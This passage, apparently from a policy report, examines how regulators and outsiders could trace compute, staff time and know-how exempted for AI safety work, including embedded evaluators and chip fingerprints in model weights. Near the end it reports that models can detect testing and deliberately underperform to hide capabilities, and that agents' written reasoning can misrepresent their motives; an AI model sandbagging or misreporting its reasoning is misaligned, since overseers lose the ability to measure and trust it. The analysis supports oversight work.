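The European Commission's guidelines exclude the training of teacher models, so they would give 0%. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher, because leaving it out can make a model look much cheaper than it was. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the model V3 had learned from.

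Counting the whole teacher has the same drawback as the compute causal graph, since the result hardly depends on how much the student learned from the teacher. If the teacher has 100 billion weights, generating a token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so 10^23 FLOP is enough for 500 billion tokens. A student with 50 billion weights would train on about 17 trillion tokens, 3% of them generated by the teacher.

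The same exempted compute also counts again for every new student. If the developer trained ten students this way, their exempted compute would total 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute the exempted chips actually performed. If a student became the teacher for another model of the same size, the exempted share would fall to 10%, then to 8% in the next generation, without ever reaching zero.

Publishing the teacher could remove it from the count, because Casper and colleagues exempt open models that a developer obtains for free. They suggest closing this loophole by counting anything the same developer released recently, for example within the six months before work on the new model began. The fictional developer could still cut its exempted share from 13% to 0% by publishing the teacher and waiting seven months to start on the student.

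## Can staff time and know-how be traced?

A developer can record how many hours its staff spend on a project, as law firms do for billing, but it can't record everything they learn. Know-how, such as which experiments failed and which settings to try first, stays with people when a project ends and goes with them to their next team or employer. If an engineer on the fictional developer's safety team transfers to the product team, the personnel system records the date, but no storage log or chip receipt shows what the engineer remembers.

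Time records are therefore most useful for checking promises about staff time, such as a promise that ten people will work on safety. Finding out whether those people's ideas reached a commercial model requires other evidence, including documents, code and interviews.

### Timesheets and effort reports

American universities have accounted for researchers' time for decades, because federal grants pay part of many researchers' salaries. Under the federal grant rules (2 CFR 200.430), a university must base the salaries it charges to a grant on records that accurately reflect the work. The records must cover everything the university pays the person to do, including teaching and work on other grants, and the shares assigned to these activities can't add up to more than 100%. A university may charge estimates at first, but it must review them afterwards and correct any significant errors.

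Many universities meet these requirements with effort reports. Once or a few times a year, a researcher or someone else who knows about the work signs a statement that, for example, 40% of the researcher's effort went to one grant and 60% to teaching. The rules allow these figures to be imprecise, since academics often teach, do research and handle administration at the same time.

A percentage also doesn't show how many hours someone worked. Half of a 60-hour week is 30 hours and half of a 40-hour week is 20, but both appear as 50% in an effort report. That is enough to divide a salary, but someone tracing labour into a model would also want the hours.

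In a series of audits in the late 2000s, the inspector general of the National Science Foundation found effort reports that had been signed late or by people with no suitable way to verify the work. In 2008, Yale University paid $7.6 million to settle the government's claims about its federal grants, including an allegation that some researchers had charged all of their summer effort to grants while spending a significant part of it on unrelated work.

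These cases show that a signature adds little to a report's reliability if the person signing relies on memory and has a financial reason to give a certain answer. A developer that has pledged staff time to safety has a similar reason to overstate its safety hours. The cases don't provide an error rate for effort reports in general. An auditor can easily show that someone signed a report six months late, but can rarely establish what a professor did in a particular week.

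Defence contractors face stricter checks. Their employees are expected to record their time every day, and government auditors make unannounced visits, called floor checks, to compare the records with what people are doing. An auditor could check a safety team the same way, but would see only what people were working on that day.

### Measuring researchers' time with software

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee it. For one metric, software would monitor researchers' screens and sort their time into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings and reviewing AI-generated work. The company would then report the mean and median share of time its researchers spent on each activity.

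This would avoid relying on memory, but the software would miss time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and it couldn't measure how hard someone was concentrating. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as moderately feasible because somebody still has to write the software and deal with employees' privacy concerns.

The metric was designed to measure automation and would need changes before it could trace staff time. An hour of debugging falls in the same category whether the code belongs to a safety experiment or a commercial product. The company would have to label each hour with a project, and the software could check that label against the files open on the screen.

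Averages can also hide misuse. If one of the ten safety staff spent the whole quarter on the commercial model and the other nine spent no time on it, the team's median share would be 0% and its mean share 10%. An auditor would need each person's figures, which are much more sensitive than a company-wide average. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive metrics only to a limited group, such as outside auditors or government officials.

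Chan and colleagues also propose counting the researchers on each team. Personnel departments already have this information, and outsiders can estimate some of it from LinkedIn profiles. The count would show, for example, that a safety team had shrunk from ten people to six. But it would not change if a company moved its best safety researchers to the product team and replaced them with beginners. To detect that, they would also track seniority and rough indicators of performance, such as salaries, code contributions and the compute each researcher may use.

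### One quarter of the safety team's hours

Suppose the fictional developer's ten safety staff log 5,000 hours in the quarter. They spend 1,500 of these building a tool that monitors models for attempts to cheat on their tasks. After the quarter ends, the product team uses the tool to train the commercial model, penalising the model whenever the tool detects cheating.

| Logged work | Hours | Counted under a purpose test | Counted under a use test |
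|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Tests for dangerous skills | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Research that nobody has used yet | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Meetings and administration | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 0 | 1,500 |

The purpose test counts no hours because the staff did all the work for safety, while the use test counts the 1,500 hours spent on a tool the product team adopted. If the rule only requires the developer to assign ten people to safety research, the developer has kept its promise either way.

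The use test requires evidence that the timesheets don't contain. When the staff submitted them, nobody had used the tool in commercial training, so an auditor who finalized the count at the end of the quarter would have recorded zero hours. Later, the auditor would have to find the tool in the product team's code and match it to the project label on the timesheets. If the product team had copied only one component, which took 300 hours to write, the auditor would have to decide whether to count those hours or all 1,500. The code's change history might show who wrote the component and when, but probably not how long it took.

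Timesheet errors matter less than these choices, though they aren't negligible. If every person wrongly assigned 5% of their time to safety, the total error would be 250 hours, or half of what one person works in a quarter.

The timesheets would not record know-how. For example, a safety researcher might tell a colleague over lunch that the commercial model cheats mostly on tasks with badly written tests, and the product team might then rewrite the tests. Neither person would log the ten-minute conversation, though it might improve the model more than the monitoring tool does.

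### How learning from human feedback reached products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of alignment research becoming part of commercial AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems for goals that are hard to write as a formula, a difficulty they saw as a safety problem. In one experiment, people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the clip that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

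The method first trains a reward model to predict people's choices. If the reward model gives two outputs the scores *r*A and *r*B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

*e*^(*r*A) / (*e*^(*r*A) + *e*^(*r*B))

An output that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices, then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly.

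OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2020, they used it to train a model with 1.3 billion weights to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to those of a model with 12 billion weights that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. OpenAI then used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Anthropic used it to train Claude.

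Some of the know-how moved between companies with the people who had it. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic. Jan Leike, who also co-wrote it, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he worked on InstructGPT, and later to Anthropic. The method's history is easy to follow in the published papers, but it is much harder to separate what these people remembered about making it work from what anyone could have read.

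One reading of this history is that safety research supplied a step that made language models easy to sell. If a regulator had exempted the researchers' time and compute in 2017 because the work was for safety, the exemption would have helped to build ChatGPT. On this reading, exempting safety work from a limit on AI development can speed up the development that the limit was meant to slow.

The other reading is that the research succeeded. It was meant to make AI systems do what people want, and it would have been of little use if nobody had applied it to real systems. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI progress only a little, partly because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, work nearly as well. If he is right, companies would have released useful assistants at about the same time without the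 method.

Nobody can rerun those years without the research, so we can't test which reading is right. The case also may not be typical, since people remember it because the method succeeded. But on either reading, a product can come to depend on work done sincerely for safety, and this can take five years. A rule about safety staff should therefore state whether products may use their results.

### Searching for know-how

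Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether organisations are obeying a ban on certain AI research, and several could help trace know-how. They would need some adaptation, because under a ban, evidence of the research is enough to show a violation. A safety team's research is allowed, so the auditor has to show that its results reached a product.

Inspectors could start with work records, requiring a company to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of its computing jobs, and to hand over a selection on request. Scher suggests comparing these records with things the company can't hide, such as its product releases. If the commercial model suddenly stopped cheating on its tasks and the records didn't show how, an inspector would have a reason to ask. A signed ledger of the company's code would make it harder to falsify the code's history later. Scher still considers records weaker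 evidence than having auditors permanently on site.

An AI system could review the company's code and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. For the fictional developer, it could look for parts of the monitoring tool in the product team's code. The inspectors would need to be sure that the review covered all the code and that nobody had manipulated the AI system. An engineer who understood the tool could also write a new version from scratch, which would share the original's idea but none of its code.

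Interviews are better suited to tracing ideas. An inspector can ask the engineer who wrote the web-page filter where the idea came from, and ask the safety team whom they told. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. However, people forget, and often sincerely believe that someone else's idea was their own. They may also be reluctant to contradict their employer.

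Statements signed by five or more employees are easy to collect, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. US law requires executives to personally certify their company's financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements, and similar penalties would make the employees' statements more credible. But five employees could still truthfully sign that they know of no transfer from the safety team if it happened in a conversation none of them heard. Whistleblowers may know more, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects using their information.

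Inspectors could also review large training runs for new methods, as they would with the whitelist in MIRI's draft agreement. The review would miss methods that a company uses only on unmonitored chips, and it wouldn't show where a method came from. An inspector who found the safety team's technique in the commercial run would still need records or interviews to determine whether the product team had invented it independently.

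### Inspectors inside the company

Whole-Lab Inspection, a plan from AI Frontiers, would have American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could combine most of these sources. They could read the company's messages, logs and code, question employees at their desks, and use AI agents to search for suspicious material. They would be more likely than any other outsider to trace an idea from a safety team's message to a change in the product team's code.

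According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data. Such recordings would be far more detailed than timesheets. They could also turn staff time into another kind of direct use, as training data. If the fictional developer recorded a safety researcher finding a bug and trained its commercial coding model on the recording, part of the researcher's know-how would enter the model as data. An auditor could trace the recording through the training data's manifest, like any other file.

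Reading everything that employees write seriously intrudes on their privacy, which AI Frontiers discusses much more briefly than trade secrets. The monitoring could also make the evidence worse, because researchers who know that an inspector reads their messages may have their most sensitive conversations in person.

The trade secret objection is especially strong for know-how. An inspector who has learned how a company trains its models can't unlearn it and may later advise a competitor or a government.

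Scher warns that governments could also misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even well-meaning inspectors could do damage, for example by stopping permitted work they had misunderstood. A secure channel for whistleblowers gives a government little new power to misuse, while monitoring software on every researcher's computer gives it a great deal. Scher suggests automated checks that involve a human reviewer only when they find something suspicious. These would protect privacy better, but they are more likely to recognise copied code than a borrowed idea.

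### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, as their chief executives promised in September 2026. The negotiations were difficult, and The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

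The companies worried that evaluators would take know-how to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators while they worked, and forbidding an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would limit what evaluators learn or whom they can tell, which suggests that the companies don't expect they could trace know-how once it has leaked.

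The agreements that followed differ considerably:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
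| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information; special rule for staff discussions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, safety documents, tests of alignment and staff | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
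| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Will publish some findings, but mainly advises OpenAI's researchers |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. That is valuable for tracing know-how, though METR would have trouble following an idea that affected only a model's design.

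OpenAI announced its four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to source code, training data and technical documentation, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI decides in advance which employees they may talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams.

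Apollo's terms, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, would make know-how particularly hard to trace. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a commercial model relies on a method from a safety project. If the idea passed between teams in conversation, there may be no independent evidence, and OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could still say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

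Critics, including a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said these terms fell far short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

None of these evaluators is assigned to trace earmarked resources. At OpenAI, they examine how models behave and whether safeguards work, and thezvi notes that none of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. With that kind of access, an evaluator could compare a team's declared purpose with its messages and code. Whether the evaluator could publish the evidence would depend on how broadly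 the company interpreted its right to redact.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents already do much of the work at leading developers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked.

Agents are easier to trace than people in some ways. Chan and colleagues point out that agents produce extensive logs, including written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which wouldn't be practical or socially acceptable with people. Suppose an agent on the fictional product team writes the web-page filter after opening the safety team's report on flattery. The log would show when it opened the report and what it wrote next. A human engineer might have read the same report months earlier and forgotten where the idea came from.

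The logs are useful only if someone can read them. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the researchers acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one researcher said the agents' analyses often missed key details. An agent's written reasoning can also be misleading about why it did something. If a new model learns from the logs of earlier agents during training, their know-how moves into its weights, and its own logs won't show where that know-how came from.

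When agents do the work, their labour uses compute, but it may use too little to notice in the compute accounts. If the fictional safety team had six agent hours for each of its 5,000 staff hours, its agents would work for 30,000 hours in the quarter. Suppose each agent uses a model with 100 billion weights and processes 200,000 tokens an hour. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the total is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At 10% utilisation, that would take about 3,300 chip-hours, or less than 0.1% of the exempted chips' time. Larger models or agents that process more tokens would use more, but even a hundred times as much compute would take only about 8% of the chips' time.

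A rule about staff time would not cover any of the work done by AI agents. Suppose agents do most of the work on the monitoring tool, and the safety staff spend 150 hours supervising them instead of 1,500 hours building it. Under the use test, the staff's contribution to the commercial model falls by 90%, although the product team receives the same tool. A rule about compute might still cover the agents' work if they ran on exempted chips, but neither rule would cover it if they ran on unrestricted chips.

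Chan and colleagues propose measuring compute spending as a share of all spending on AI research and development, which could reveal such a shift. Suppose the fictional developer's chips cost $3 an hour each, or $65 million in total for the quarter, and its 50 researchers cost $12.5 million. Compute is then 84% of the total. If the developer replaced 40 of the researchers with agents running on its existing chips, the share would rise to 96%. An auditor would know that the timesheets covered much less of the research than before, and that the agents' logs had become the main record of who did what.

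## What can outsiders infer without internal records?

Journalists, rival companies and foreign governments usually can't read a developer's job logs, timesheets or messages. But they can find out roughly what it pays for chips, how much electricity its data centres can draw, and which models it releases. This is enough to estimate large quantities, such as how much of the developer's compute went into the models it sells. It is much less useful for estimating small quantities, because an outsider usually has to calculate those by subtracting one estimate from another.

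### From power and money to chips

To infer how a developer used its compute, outsiders start by estimating the total. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it rented could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, using Nvidia's specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

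Outsiders can check estimates of a company's compute against its reported spending. According to media reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. At $2 an hour, a typical price for an H100, that pays for about 910,000 H100s running all year. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the start of the year and 1.7 million at the end, an average of around a million.

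The next step is to estimate how much of the total went into known training runs:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The fictional developer's commercial run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is 6.25 million chip-hours, or about $19 million at $3 an hour. An outsider wouldn't know the utilisation or the price. With the ranges that Denain and Wu assume, 15% to 35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3 an hour, the estimated cost could be anywhere from $11 million to $50 million. The outsider would often have to estimate the FLOP as well.

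### OpenAI's compute spending in 2024

Epoch AI's estimate relied on press reports that cited investor documents. These listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized," or spread in OpenAI's accounts, over multiple years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how it distinguished training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development.

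It then estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, there was better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so Epoch AI multiplied three ranges:

| Input for GPT-4.5 | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

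Multiplying the three low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives $1.2 billion. All three are unlikely to be low or high at once. If the inputs are independent and log-normally distributed, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million. Estimates for other models are proportionally even less certain. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the high estimate of training compute is a hundred times the low one.

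These errors don't change the main conclusion. Final runs would have to cost about five times the estimate to make up half of the $5 billion. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, research and development would come to $6 billion, and the final runs' share would fall from 9.6% to 8%.

Epoch AI also checked the spending total against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its reported large losses. Compute spending of about $6 billion is consistent with both, but so is $5 billion or $7 billion.

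### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu had better totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, because both companies disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax reported spending $141 million on research and development compute over a year, and Z.ai reported $216 million, excluding hardware it owned. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the cost of models released over a year that began one quarter later, since companies pay for training before release.

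The margin of error comes from 50,000 simulations with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP figures. Each simulation applied the same price and utilisation to every model, on the assumption that these depend mostly on market conditions. If the assumed price is too high, it is too high for every model, so adding more models doesn't average out the error.

An estimate can depend heavily on a single model. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of the company's final runs, but the model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million (a 90% interval). Leaving out the Hailuo models reduces the final runs' share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could exclude Hailuo's final runs but not its experiments.

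A company that is behind the leaders can copy what works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this theory, but if Hailuo is excluded, its share is about the same as Z.ai's, which doesn't fit. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

Their article also gives utilisation in reinforcement learning as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. A run at 1% utilisation needs five times as much chip time as the same run at 5%, so the choice of range could matter a lot for models with long post-training.

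### Why the remainder can't be divided

Subtracting the cost of OpenAI's final training runs from its spending on research and development compute leaves about $4.5 billion, which includes any spending on safety research. To isolate the safety research, an outsider would have to estimate everything else in that remainder and subtract it too.

Each subtraction makes the result smaller and its error larger. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Suppose an outsider makes these estimates of the fictional developer's spending in the quarter, at $3 per chip-hour:

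| Item | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $65 million | $13 million |
| Final run of the commercial model | $19 million | $6 million |
| Other commercial work | $33 million | $10 million |
| Remainder, attributed to safety research | $13 million | $17 million |

The three estimates at the top have errors of about 20% to 30%, but the remainder has an error of more than 130%. The remainder happens to equal the cost of the exempted chips exactly, but the outsider cannot know this.

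Errors in different items can also have the same cause. Suppose the $65 million comes from a financial filing and is exact, but the outsider calculated the other two items using a price per chip-hour that is 20% too high. Those items then come to $62 million instead of $52 million. The remainder falls from $13 million to less than $3 million, which would make it look as if the developer had abandoned most of its safety research.

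Even a precise remainder wouldn't show what the work was for. Safety research would have cost $45 million if it took 1% of OpenAI's $4.5 billion, and $900 million if it took 20%. The investor documents, electricity use and list of released models could be identical in both cases. The remainder also changes by $1 billion depending on how many years OpenAI is assumed to have spread its research costs over, which is more than the $855 million difference between the two cases. Outsiders therefore couldn't use this breakdown to check OpenAI's 20% pledge, even if everyone agreed on what the pledge meant.

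Outsiders often can't even divide compute between parts of a company. Google has said that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes running Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI can't tell whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Google as a whole had far more.

### Did DeepSeek use restricted chips?

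The claim that DeepSeek trained models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips is a good test of how far outsiders can trace restricted compute. American export controls forbid shipping these chips, which succeeded Hopper chips such as the H100, to China without a licence.

In December 2025, the news site The Information cited six people who said that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes the alleged route, in which Nvidia or its partners legally installed and tested the chips in Southeast Asia, and dealers then took the servers apart, moved them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this but that it follows up any report of smuggling.

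In February 2026, an unnamed senior American official made a similar claim in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official said the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy criticised American export controls in general terms.

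Representative John Moolenaar's claim about Nvidia and DeepSeek is sometimes mentioned alongside these, but it concerns know-how. He wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek get more out of the older H800 chip.

None of these claims came with evidence that an outsider could check. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to supply some by looking for traces of the chips in the models' published weights. Unemployment Labs published his analysis, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, on November 12, 2026.

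A program generates a model's random starting weights from a number called a seed and divides the work among many parallel workers on the chip. The number of workers determines where each random number ends up. The first of four workers, for example, fills positions 1, 5 and 9, while the first of five fills positions 1, 6 and 11. The usual software sets the number of workers according to how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* lists 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for the Blackwell B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

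Training changes most of these numbers, but some survive, such as the weights for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers, then tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search.

He also tested real chips. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) reports that a Hopper H100 reproduced the surviving values in DeepSeek-V3, an older model, and a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights in the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

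Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) adds that the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The method also classified models from Alibaba, Tencent and several other Chinese companies as Hopper-trained.

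The only alternative DePue found was an AMD chip with half or more of its processing units switched off. He could rule this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some numbers differently. Of 377 surviving values where the two would differ, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since a developer would have little reason to run AMD chips with so many units switched off.

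### What the weights can reveal about chips

A released model can therefore reveal which type of chip created its starting values. Unemployment Labs says this "supports, without proving" the claim that Blackwell chips also did the training. The inference is reasonable because a training program normally creates these values when a run begins, on the chips it is about to use. However, creating them is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could do it on one cluster and train on another.

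Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. This is only Epoch AI's best guess. If it is right, a large Chinese model is less likely to have been pre-trained on domestic chips, but it could still have been trained on Hopper chips.

Models can also inherit a fingerprint from an earlier model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro started from the weights of Kimi K3, so the six models represent at most five separate pre-training runs. In another Moonshot model, most of the weights match Hopper and a small part matches Blackwell.

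A model's weights don't show where the chips used to train it were located or who owned them. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in countries such as Malaysia, which Tom's Hardware believes is legal. The same chip can be restricted in one location and unrestricted in another, but it would leave the same fingerprint in both cases.

DePue's estimates of how many chips the companies used are much weaker. He calculated that V4-Flash needed 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. For all five runs together, Barik gives an estimate of 12,000 chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI*. The total has a proportionally narrower range because some errors cancel out when the estimates are added, but a mistaken assumption about efficiency would affect all five runs in the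 same direction. According to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the researchers aren't confident in these numbers. The companies had not commented in the reports The Vanguard reviewed.

Outside checks were incomplete in mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he didn't name them, and both companies compete with the developers he investigated. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. *SeedPrints*, a paper on tracing a model's ancestry, gives the general idea some independent support. It found that a model's random starting values create biases in its predictions before any training, and it uses these biases as a lasting fingerprint that identifies the seed but not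 the chip.

The method requires published weights, which most leading American companies don't release. A developer can also avoid leaving a fingerprint by creating the starting values with different software. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The official who spoke to Reuters had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips, but an ordinary change of software would also leave no fingerprint. Public statements often don't identify the chips either. Hugging Face's *ai hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no public sign of the training chips in more than 40% of the cases it analysed.

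The method would rarely help with exempted chips. The fictional developer's 2,000 exempted chips are the same type as its other 8,000, so a model would have the same fingerprint whichever chips it was created on. A regulator could require the developer to use registered seeds on the exempted chips. That would identify models created on those chips, but not models that the developer created elsewhere and then trained on the exempted chips.

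### Unexplained improvements in capability

Outsiders can also test what a model can do. If an agreement limits both compute and research on better methods, new models should improve very little. A large improvement would suggest that the developer had used an input it didn't declare. Scher suggests such independent tests for cases where inspectors can see little of the development process. Testers need access to the model, so they can't detect a project that stays entirely secret.

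Suppose the fictional developer is under such an agreement, and its models' score on a test of 500 questions rises from 60% to 66%. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so the rise could be luck. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would be about 1 point, and luck could not plausibly explain the same rise.

The inspectors would still need to know how much improvement to expect from permitted work. Scher points out that researchers have little basis for predicting how a model's inputs will affect its capabilities. If permitted changes such as cleaning the data could have added anywhere from 0 to 8 points, they could account for a rise of 6 points. A developer could also use a forbidden method and stay within the expected range.

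Even if the rise were too large for permitted work to explain, outsiders couldn't tell which undeclared input caused it. The developer might have used exempted chips, trained on a restricted dataset, distilled a rival's model, or hired someone with a good idea. Inspectors would need records or interviews to find out which.

Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Scher says current tests aren't robust to this. A new model that deliberately answers badly can hide a real improvement. If only the old model did so, inspectors will see an improvement that never happened. Scher therefore treats a suspicious result only as a reason to investigate further.

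### When to trust an inferred flow

An estimate is more reliable if it starts from a closed total, one that nothing can enter or leave without the estimator noticing. The world's stock of AI chips fits this description poorly. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if data centres take one quarter to install new chips, or about 12 million if they take two. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was around 20% to 30%, depending on that delay. Counting chips by owner can also mislead, because owners can rent them out. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic.

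It also helps if separate measurements agree. For OpenAI in 2025, power and spending data led to similar estimates. For Anthropic they didn't. According to an internal OpenAI memo, Anthropic had over 70% of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, but the memo could also be wrong, since it came from a competitor. Two news reports count as separate evidence only if they don't rely on the same informants. DePue's analysis adds more to the case against DeepSeek than another anonymous official would, because it doesn't rely on informants.

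The evidence should also have few other explanations. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers. Denain and Wu give this little weight because the model could have learned to do this from AI-generated text on the web. The match between V4-Flash and a Blackwell chip is much harder to explain in another way.

Finally, the effect must be larger than the error. DePue measured how far each match exceeded what chance would produce. The best accidental match in his search would be about 8 standard deviations above chance, and the strongest results for the six models were between 49 and 1,385. The outsider's estimate of the fictional developer's safety spending has a standard error of $17 million, so the remainder would have to be about $34 million before the outsider could be fairly sure it wasn't zero. But running all the exempted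 chips for the quarter costs only $13 million.

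## What happens to the trail when resources are mixed?

A developer gets more work out of its chips by pooling them, because each job can start on whichever chips are free. Suppose the fictional developer's 2,000 exempted chips join the other 8,000 in one pool, and nobody records which chips ran which job. An auditor then has only totals, which rule out some possibilities but often not enough to show whether the developer broke a rule.

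### The range that totals allow

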